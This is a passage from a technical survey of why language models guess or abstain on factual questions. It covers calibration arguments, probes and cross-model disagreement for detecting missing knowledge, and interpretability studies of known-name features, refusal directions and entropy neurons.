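Argon knows fewer of the facts than Opus but gives about an eighth as many wrong answers, so missing knowledge cannot be the only cause of guessing. Argon probably makes fewer errors because its developers trained it differently, so it declines questions that Opus would attempt. Settings may also matter. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort, and the SimpleQA experiment shows that instructions alone can change how often a model abstains.

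Opus and Argon have nearly equal net scores because Opus's extra right answers make up for its extra wrong ones. If the penalty were 3 and the answers stayed the same, Argon would score 42 and Opus about 14. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, on an earlier version of the test. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and Argon's rate fell to 4% while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to dismiss.

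Even an ideal model would have a rate above zero. Suppose a calibrated model attempts 70 of 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and abstains on the other 30. It gets 56 right and 14 wrong, so its rate is 14/44, or 32%, although every attempt was worth making under this scoring. The rate counts a wrong answer given with 80% confidence the same as a wrong birthday guessed from 365 dates, so it can't show how many errors were guesses of the second kind.

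## Probes that separate missing knowledge from open choices

A developer who wants a model to abstain only when it lacks a fact needs a signal other than the model's output probabilities. Pretraining may produce this signal in the hidden states, even though it rewards only good next-token probabilities, because what a predictor should learn from an outcome depends on why it was unsure.

### Why the second prediction matters

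Before any toss, a predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 for the fair coin, for the coin that always lands the same way, and for a bent coin whose bias could be anything. After one head, the probability of another is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but it is 1 for the coin that always lands the same way and 2/3 for the bent coin. The 2/3 follows if all values of b, the bent coin's chance of heads, are equally plausible from 0 to 1 before the first toss. The probability of two heads is then the average of b², which is 1/3, and dividing this by 1/2, the probability of one head, gives 2/3.

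An article that has named the largest lake in Sweden will use the same name later, so a model that began with 50% each for Vänern and Vättern should give the printed name nearly 100% from then on. In a list of fair coin tosses, earlier results don't help predict later ones, so the model should keep giving heads and tails 50% each.

Suppose that half of the cases in a text are facts with two equally plausible answers, half are fair coins, and each case comes up twice. A predictor that can't tell facts from coins should give a 75% probability that the first outcome repeats, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. A predictor that can tell them apart gives 100% for facts and 50% for coins, so it loses 0 bits on facts and 1 bit on coins, or 0.5 bits on average. Learning the distinction would therefore reduce pretraining loss by an average of 0.31 bits on the second outcome of each case.

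The argument has two gaps. First, it applies only when the text reports a new toss. If a story mentions one toss twice, the result is as fixed as the name of the lake, so a model also has to recognise whether the text reports a new event. Second, the distinction doesn't help a model predict the first outcome. A transformer could work out which kind of case it is only at the second outcome, by using attention to look back at the earlier text. But a system that abstains needs the distinction before it gives its first answer. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why models might represent the difference, which is that factual tokens may depend more on earlier text, but they acknowledge that the benefit is less clear than for other internal representations.

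### Learning from two answers

Johnson and colleagues measure this difference in updating by training a model to predict one answer while it sees another. The method needs pairs of answers because single outcomes can't reveal a predictor's ignorance without further assumptions, just as one toss can't distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands the same way.

Write p(y) for the probability a model gives to answer y, and p(y | y) for the probability it gives to y after seeing someone else answer y. The measure is

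V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

If the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, V equals the variance of the true probability of y across all the questions the model can't tell apart. Two people answer the same question independently, so the chance that both say y is the square of y's true probability. Averaged over the questions, this square equals p(y) × p(y | y). Subtracting p(y)², the square of the average, leaves the variance. A variance of zero means p(y) is the true probability for every one of these questions.

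The ratio C = p(y) / p(y | y) serves as a confidence score:

| Coin | Heads at first | Heads after one head | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bent, bias unknown | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Always lands the same way | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that could never be right is at most the average of 1 − C. For the coin that always lands the same way, this limit is one half, which is exactly how often a guess would be wrong.

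They tested this on a small transformer trained from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training replies were random true statements about the digit, such as whether it is even or how it is spelled. A reply could therefore have a low probability because the model hadn't learned the digit or because there are many ways to describe it. Over the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false replies was generally slightly below the limit. Discarding replies whose C was far from 1 worked as well as or better than discarding those with a low probability or those that disagreed with other samples. However, C sometimes exceeded 1, which would be impossible if the model were perfectly calibrated, and in rare cases it reached ten thousand or more, usually after a malformed reply.

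The researchers gave this model pairs of independent answers, which are rare in ordinary text. So the experiment shows that a transformer can learn the distinction from suitable data, but not that pretraining teaches it.

### What a small transformer keeps apart

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers with plain next-token prediction on sequences from artificial random processes. One process they describe repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random bit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "0 1" can work out that the next bit is the random one. A reader who sees "1 0" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, in which case the next bit must be 0, or the fixed 0 that starts the cycle, in which case the next bit must be 1. Both possibilities are equally likely. The right prediction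 is therefore 50/50 after either sequence, but the next bit is random only after "0 1".

The reader's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each position the process might be in. Write it as a row of numbers η. For each token x, a matrix Tₓ gives the chance of moving from one position to another while producing x. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

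Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to look for these belief states in the transformers' hidden states. Their most relevant test used a process that produces two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The transformer did not merge these states, even though it doesn't need to distinguish them to predict the next token. Distances between the belief states recovered from the transformer closely matched the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

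The regression worked only on the hidden states of all the layers together, because no single layer contained the full belief state. The last layer represented it poorly, presumably because that layer needs only the information that determines the next token. A probe that reads one layer, as most do, could therefore miss a distinction that the model represents.

These transformers learned processes with three to five hidden positions and two or three tokens, which are much simpler than natural language. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformers use the belief states to update. Good prediction doesn't require states that a linear probe can read, since a hand-built transformer solves the same three-bit process without them.

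The reader also lacks something different here. After "1 0", more training wouldn't help, since 50/50 is the true distribution given those two bits. This uncertainty is irreducible if we hold the passage constant, as the lake and coin examples require. So the study supports only the claim that next-token training can lead a transformer to distinguish between states that have identical predictions. We would need to test a real language model to find out whether it does the same for facts it failed to learn.

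### A larger model as the answer key

Real text doesn't come with labels showing whether the next token was a fact or an open choice, so Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model to label a small model's uncertainty. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the larger one is nearly certain, more knowledge could evidently have made the token predictable, so they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both models are uncertain, they label it "aleatoric-like".

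In their main experiments the small model was LLaMA 7B, and LLaMA 30B or 65B supplied the labels. The text came from about 71,600 Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorised them. The researchers prepared the data as follows:

1. They ran both models on every article and calculated the entropy of each prediction.
2. They kept the tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. Within so narrow a band, the small model's entropy says almost nothing about the larger model's.
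3. Of these, they kept only tokens for which the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. This leaves a wide gap between the two classes.
4. They discarded tokens until each preceding token occurred equally often in both classes, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning, say, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

They then trained a linear probe on the small model's middle layer to predict the label. The larger model is used only to create the labels, so the probe must rely on the small model's hidden state. The table gives the AUC and the best result from the small model's entropy alone. They trained all the probes only on Wikipedia.

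| Test | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, entropy alone | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, probe | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Computer code, probe | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament, probe | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Question forums, probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

On Wikipedia text, the small model is about equally unsure of all these tokens, but its hidden state still shows which ones would be easy for a larger model to predict. The probe loses some accuracy on other kinds of text but stays well above chance. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved the results. In tests with Llama 2, the probe's AUC was 0.90 for both the pretrained model and the chat version, so post-training doesn't seem to remove this information, even though it often damages calibration.

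The gap between the classes makes the task easier than any real one because it removes every token on which the larger model is moderately sure. When the researchers kept those tokens and set the threshold between the classes at 1 bit, the accuracy of the probe trained with labels from LLaMA 65B fell from 85% to 75%, and its AUC fell to 0.83. Predictions based on entropy alone were 56% accurate. Most of the probe's new errors were on tokens near the threshold, where the label is nearly arbitrary.

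Natural text makes detection harder, because the larger model is rarely confident about tokens that the small model is uncertain about. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes to predict the larger model's exact entropy, without balancing the classes. When the nonlinear probe predicted less than 1 bit, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 14% of the tokens where the larger model's entropy was that low. The linear probe found 2%. A system that used these probes to warn users about missing knowledge would miss most cases of it.

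### The larger model's own ignorance

The labels are least reliable for the facts that models are most likely to invent. One test passage, an article about Anastas Ngjela, apparently breaks off partway through the date of death. The date is a fact, but LLaMA 30B was unsure of it, so the labelling scheme treats it as an open choice. The same would happen with Adam Kalai's birthday. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the aleatoric-like class covers open choices, facts that neither model knows, and mixtures of the two.

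The probe therefore predicts whether a larger model would be confident, which can differ from whether the token has one right answer. The two models were also trained on largely the same text, so they probably lack many of the same facts. Labels from LLaMA 65B gave almost the same results as labels from 30B. The researchers suggest that the 30B model may already have enough knowledge for this purpose, but we would also see this result if the 30B and 65B models had nearly the same gaps in knowledge.

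A larger model that has memorised a passage also predicts the free choices in it confidently, so the scheme wrongly labels them as facts. The researchers chose new articles to avoid this. Even without memorisation, a larger model may learn patterns in obscure idioms or old verb forms that look like free choices to a human reader. Labelling these patterns epistemic is correct by the definition used here, because they are learnable, though few people would call them facts.

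Labels from a database would avoid the problem. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this with Wikidata, a collection of facts derived from Wikipedia. A prompt asking who wrote a given book has one right answer, while a prompt asking for a book by a given author has several. They gave up because they couldn't write varied enough prompts and the models often didn't respond as expected. Using a database still seems better than using a larger model, at least for simple facts.

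### A sense for ignorance, or for kinds of word?

Dates, names and technical terms are the typical cases in which the larger model is sure and the small one is not, so a probe might just learn to recognise places where a date or a name comes next. The researchers balanced the preceding token, which rules out the simplest version of this shortcut, and a probe that saw only that token's input vector did no better than entropy alone (0.54). But two or three earlier tokens together can still reveal that a year comes next, and the researchers didn't balance those.

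To test how much such cues could explain, Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on different layers of Pythia 1.4B. After one layer, attention has already combined information from all the tokens so far, but the model has done little further computation on it. They therefore treat the performance of a probe on this layer as a rough upper limit for shallow cues. This probe separated the classes fairly well, and probes on the middle layers did better. So some of Pythia's AUC of 0.87 probably comes from the wording of the passage. They report no such comparison for LLaMA, where the results are stronger.

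The success on code and parliamentary speeches is evidence against shortcuts specific to Wikipedia, but weaker evidence against general ones. For example, the middle of a rare name looks much the same in any kind of text, and a model that knows the name can usually predict the next piece easily.

Recognising that a fact comes next is a legitimate way to detect missing knowledge. A person who can't name the largest lake in Sweden also relies on the wording to see that the question has one answer. Since the small model is about equally unsure about every token in the test, a sign that the next token states a fact is enough to show that knowledge is missing. But shortcuts like this undermine the stronger claim that the model represents its lack of knowledge about a particular fact. The probe could succeed by classifying sentences, while only the model's output reflects how much it knows about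 each one. Ahdritz and colleagues also didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the output would change accordingly, so the probe can't show that the model uses the information.

### Feeding a guess back to the model

Their second method needs no probe and no training, and it comes closer to testing what the model does. It applies the update argument directly. Take a passage on which the model is unsure, add one of the model's own likely next tokens, and place the result before a second copy of the passage:

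[separator] The largest lake in Sweden is Vättern [separator] The largest lake in Sweden is

If the model lacks the fact, seeing the first copy should make it likely to repeat "Vättern". If the sentence could continue in many ways, one example should change its prediction little. The researchers repeat this for several likely tokens and record the lowest resulting entropy. A low value suggests missing knowledge even if the guess is wrong, because the test measures only how readily the model repeats it. Johnson and colleagues similarly show a model its own reply as if it were another person's answer, but they first train the model on real pairs of answers.

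Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a transformer can learn to update selectively. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits. The first bit showed the type of question, the next bits identified it, and the last was the answer. For one type, they drew each question's answer at random once and kept it fixed. For the other, they drew a new answer every time. The training prompts sometimes contained an earlier copy of the question with an answer. In the examples they show, the trained model initially gave both answers roughly equal probability. When the prompt included a copy with an answer, the model switched to that answer for questions of the fixed type, even if it was wrong, and kept its probabilities for the others.

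The update argument predicts this pattern. But the first bit indicated the type to the model, and ordinary sentences have no such label.

On Wikipedia, the test worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B. Its AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71, depending on the larger model and the entropy band, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. For LLaMA 30B, with labels from 65B, the AUC was 0.61. These scores are far below the probe's, but the test needs no labels.

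The probe depended heavily on the separator. In a comparison of different separators, the AUC was 0.68 with the marker that opens a new document in LLaMA's training data, 0.62 with only the marker that closes a document, and 0.56 with no marker. The separator matters because a passage that recurs word for word within one document usually continues as it did before, whether it states a fact or a free choice, just as a second mention of one coin toss repeats the result. Copying is then the right prediction in both cases. A free choice is like a new toss only when the passage recurs in a separate document.

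The test failed on Pythia, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.54. Pythia copied the earlier passage whatever the kind of uncertainty. The researchers suspect this is because its training data mark only the ends of documents, but they didn't establish the cause. The probe did work on Pythia, so a model's hidden states can contain the information without the model using it in this test. That is also a reason for caution about what the probe's success means for LLaMA.

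### Disagreement among models

Comparing several separately trained models can reveal missing knowledge that is not apparent from one model's answers. The models may fill the same gap with different guesses, but when a choice is really open, they should all spread probability over the options in a similar way.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They measured how similar in meaning a model's answers are to one another, then subtracted their similarity to the other models' answers. For example, if a model gives the same answer every time, its answers have a similarity of 1. If their similarity to the other models' answers is only 0.3, the difference of 0.7 is a warning. If both similarities are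 0.4, the difference is zero, as it should be for an open question.

The measure was most useful when a model seemed most confident. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, its wrong answers differed from other models' answers significantly more than its right ones did. This difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied. Disagreement between models also helped most in tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. It can't reveal a misconception that all five models share.

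*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much this kind of sharing hides. It divides the avoidable part of a pretrained model's log loss, which is the model's divergence from the true distribution, into a visible part that pooling predictions across models would remove and an invisible part that would remain.

Suppose one model gives Vänern 80% and Vättern 20%, and another gives the reverse. Their losses on the right answer are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, or 1.32 on average. Pooling the predictions by multiplying the two probabilities for each lake, taking the square root and rescaling gives 50% each and a loss of 1 bit. So 0.32 bits of the average loss are visible and 1 bit is invisible. If both models had given each lake 50%, the whole avoidable loss would be invisible, because they would agree exactly as they would about a fair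 coin.

Johnson and colleagues had seen this failure in an experiment on predicting how often people choose each label for ambiguous images. The disagreement among eight separately trained networks gave an estimated average squared error of 0.014, but the real error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels, the real error rose to 0.148 while the estimate stayed at 0.014. Their best model trained on pairs of labels estimated its error on the harder version at 0.153, and the real error was 0.150.

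Both parts shrink as language models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. According to the curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to Pythia, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of what models lack, though the share would still be modest. Extending the curves to a trillion parameters gives central estimates of 13% to 33% across six sets of models. These estimates depend on the entropy of the text, which nobody knows. If that entropy were zero, the share would fall as models grow in all four public families.

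Sharing part of the training across several models saves compute but makes their disagreement a worse measure of missing knowledge, because the models also share gaps. In the study's fitted curve, models that separate halfway through training show about 63% less disagreement than independent models.

### Disagreement against probes

The same study compares disagreement with a probe modelled on the one by Ahdritz and colleagues. Both were used to predict the avoidable loss at individual tokens of recent web text. A stronger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models, stood in for the true distribution. The table gives R² for the largest models tested in each family, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

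| Family (largest size tested) | Disagreement | Entropy of one model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410M) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide (598M) | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen (14B) | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi (9.7B) | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Disagreement predicted the avoidable loss best in all four families, and in three of them the probe did worse than a constant. But in a fifth family, of small character-level models, entropy predicted this loss better than disagreement did at every size.

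The probe's collapse does not contradict the AUC of 0.94, because the two tests differ too much, most obviously in the amount of data. This probe was trained on 1,152 tokens, with another 384 used to choose the layer and decide when to stop, while Ahdritz and colleagues had tens of thousands of articles. Each hidden state of a 14-billion-parameter model contains several thousand numbers, so the probe had more weights than training examples. It did worst on the two families with the largest models, as one would expect if too few examples were the problem. Disagreement and entropy are single numbers, so fitting a straight line to them takes very little data.

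The probe also had to predict an amount rather than choose between two well-separated classes. Predictions on the wrong scale lower R² even when they rank the tokens correctly, and the study doesn't report how well the probe ranked them. The original linear probe also predicted amounts poorly. When Ahdritz and colleagues used it to predict the larger model's entropy, its mean squared error was 0.37, hardly better than the 0.39 from using the small model's entropy as the prediction.

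Disagreement between independently trained models is currently better supported than probing as a way to find gaps in a model's knowledge, if several such models are available to run. It reveals less about what any one model represents, since two models can disagree about a fact even if neither represents the fact as missing. A fairer comparison would train the probe on as much data as it had in 2024, score both methods on tokens matched for entropy, and take the answers from a database instead of a stronger model.

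## Internal features that mark a known name

Probes alone can't show that a model uses the information they find. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether it does by altering the internal features that indicate whether a model knows the person, film or city a text mentions, and observing how its output changes.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's hidden states, finds candidate features without labels. It calculates how active each of thousands of features is, then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

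hidden state ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature in the hidden state, and a₁ is its activity. Training reduces the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt hidden state and a penalty for every active feature. Because of the penalty, only a few features are active at once, and many features respond to something a person can name. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it.

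Researchers can turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state while the model is running and letting the later layers continue as usual, which is called steering. They can also remove the feature by changing the model's weights so that no layer can write along that direction. A large enough change in any direction will disturb the output, so a good experiment also includes random features for comparison.

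### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 complete statements about each name, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels contain some errors, because a model can get a fact right by guessing.

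The researchers then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, using ready-made sparse autoencoders for every layer of the pretrained models. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for all four kinds of name, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds and picked the top ones.

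One of the two top-scoring features in the smaller model is active on names like "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The other is active on names like "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Feature scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

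These scores compare only the two extremes. Names about which the model knows exactly one fact were among those discarded, so the scores provide little evidence about half-known names.

### Turning the features up and down

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer a question, for example by saying it has no access to the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names and changed one feature at a time. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-name feature reduced them greatly. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.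 The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and their effect didn't grow steadily with strength. Without steering, the model answered that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,000 its reply began with stray characters. Removing the feature is better evidence that the model normally uses it, because removal doesn't add an unnaturally large signal.

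The sparse autoencoders came from the pretrained model, which had not been trained to decline questions. The same features affect refusals in the chat model, so the distinction between known and unknown names probably arose in pretraining. Post-training then seems to have taught the model to use it to decline questions.

The pretrained model probably uses the distinction between known and unknown names to look up facts. When a model completes a sentence about a player, attention in the later layers copies facts from the last token of the name to the position where the model makes its prediction. The parts of Gemma that do this attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and turning up the known-name feature increased it.

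The features also slightly affect the chat model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it is sure it knows a certain player, film or song, Gemma leans towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with either feature shifted the answer in the expected direction.

### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, described in a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the model's feed-forward steps with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them, then graphs which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt.

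One prompt asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. When Haiku simply continues a text, without the chat format, it answers "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such a person. According to the researchers' graphs, the chat model works like this:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology.
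2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which push the same way.
3. If the model knows the name, as with Michael Jordan, known-name and known-answer features suppress both groups.
4. The features for Jordan's sport then determine the reply, "basketball".

Steering confirmed most of this. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned these features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, whereas turning up the corresponding feature in Gemma made it refuse almost every time. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they have found only part of the mechanism.

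The same circuit may explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any steering, but it invented a paper when they turned up the known-answer features. A name can thus be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer. This explanation rests on a few examples, but the steering results support it.

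This account of hallucination differs from the one based on tests that reward guessing, but the two are compatible. Training could determine how familiar a name has to be before the model answers.

### Repetitions and extensions

A small independent experiment, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reproduced only part of these findings. It used the pretrained model and boosted 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. With these features at twice their normal strength, the model's probability that Batkin plays basketball rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making basketball the top prediction. But some of the features probably encode basketball, so the experiment may have transferred a fact about Jordan rather than a signal that the name is known.

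Removing the same features reduced the probability of "basketball" for Jordan from 73% to 42%, but removing an equal number of random features reduced it about as much. Removing the 106 features shared by three famous names and absent from the unknown ones had almost no effect. The experiment found no small set of features that the prediction depends on. This doesn't refute the results on refusals, because the pretrained model wasn't refusing anything and the experiment used a different method to find features.

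Other studies suggest that the direction that triggers a refusal does not itself measure knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B along this direction just before the model's first word. Most false answers then changed to the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these replies became real refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing the hidden state, worked equally well. The opposite push turned most refusals into false answers and left the correct answers intact. So in this model the direction controls how a reply begins rather than which facts are available.

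Without steering, all 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. It didn't decline any of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, though it got two thirds of them wrong. A recent date seems to trigger refusals in this model much more strongly than a missing fact does.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, the most relevant extension for the coin and the lake, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. To represent missing knowledge, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. To represent ambiguity, they asked when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without "2006", since more than one film has that title. They also built such pairs from harmful and harmless requests. They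 then averaged the difference between the hidden states within each kind of pair, which gave three directions, one for each reason to decline.

Steering the middle layers of Qwen3-4B with any of these directions changed how often the model declined to answer. Each direction also affected refusals for the other reasons, and the researchers conclude that the three directions share a component. A system that reads only this shared component could detect that the model is inclined to decline, but not whether it lacks a fact or the question has several answers.

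In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that looks like the reverse of Haiku's, where declining is the default and familiarity has to overcome it. In ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the parts of the network that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later, often too weakly to change the outcome. The researchers tested the models on questions that have no definite answer or lack a necessary passage. For each question, they subtracted the highest logit of any token that begins a reply like "I don't know" from the highest logit of any other token. A positive result means the model is about to answer, which happened on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

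The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models differ and none of the three test sets was about unfamiliar names. In the newer study, removing the parts labelled as favouring an answer made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a part gets this label if it contributes more to answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so it may not favour answering overall.

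### Familiar names, missing facts

The clearest evidence that recognising a name differs from knowing facts about the person comes from four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked each model about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In all four models, a linear probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.99). Other measures of the models' internal activity separated famous names from obscure real ones nearly as well, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. The table shows the number of famous athletes about whom each model answered correctly.

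| Bielik model | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading required all five of a model's answers about an athlete to be right, and it counted answers cut off by the length limit as wrong, so the zero is too harsh. Even with lenient grading, the smallest model recognised nearly all the famous names but described only one in seven correctly. It typically identified the athlete and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Recognition also had almost no effect on whether the models declined to answer. The 2,520 answers about all three groups of athletes included two refusals and one hedged reply.

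*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, but the wrong one. If it completes the same sentence about the unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has no such association to use. To separate the two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the last token and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as associated with the name if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers.

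Error detection methods had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that were not associated with the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that were. After the model was trained to decline, its refusal rate was 33% for the associated errors and 82% for the others. The definition partly explains these differences, because it selects errors that depend on the name in the same way as correct answers do. But the associated errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation.

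Familiarity doesn't explain every error about a famous subject. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, which are easier to detect.

Models can also mistake invented names for known ones. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of them.

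Features at a name also can't indicate whether the model knows the particular fact a sentence needs. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the name comes before the words that determine that fact. Attention can't use later positions, so the features at the name are the same whether the sentence goes on to Obama's birthplace or to the name of his childhood dentist. They can still indicate that the model probably knows something about Obama, which is a useful cue on average because models know more facts about familiar names.

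A more specific test would look for the fact itself. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the hidden states of the model Phi-2 for real inventors with those for invented names of the same length, and translates the difference into tokens. For Tesla, the tokens include "alternating current". For Halvard Kessler, an invented name, they are only name fragments and other meaningless tokens. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that differ between right and wrong answers. The best one in a small chat model responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73, well below the AUC of probes for recognising names.

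### Neurons that flatten the distribution

A pretrained model that lacks a fact can't decline to answer the way a chat model does, but it can spread its probabilities more evenly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how certain neurons in the last feed-forward step do this. Each neuron is a single number that scales a fixed vector, which the model adds to the hidden state.

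These "entropy neurons" add unusually large vectors to the hidden state that have almost no direct effect on any logit. This is possible because the matrix that turns hidden states into logits maps certain directions almost to zero, about a dozen of the 768 in GPT-2 small. But before the model applies this matrix, LayerNorm rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If a neuron has doubled the hidden state's size by adding to those directions, LayerNorm halves everything, including the part that determines the logits.

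In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives 51%, 31% and 19%, which raises the entropy from 1.20 to 1.47 bits. This is the same as doubling the temperature, so the neuron changes the model's confidence but not its top prediction.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, first with LayerNorm free to adjust and then with its scaling fixed. Fixing the scaling removed much of the effect on loss for the six entropy neurons they selected, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to LLaMA 2 7B.

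They also found neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which are a sensible fallback when the model has little other information. On text that repeats an earlier passage, the entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. This raises the loss slightly when the repetition continues and lowers it a lot when it doesn't. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the evidence for how this works on repeated text comes only from artificial repetitions and short natural ones.

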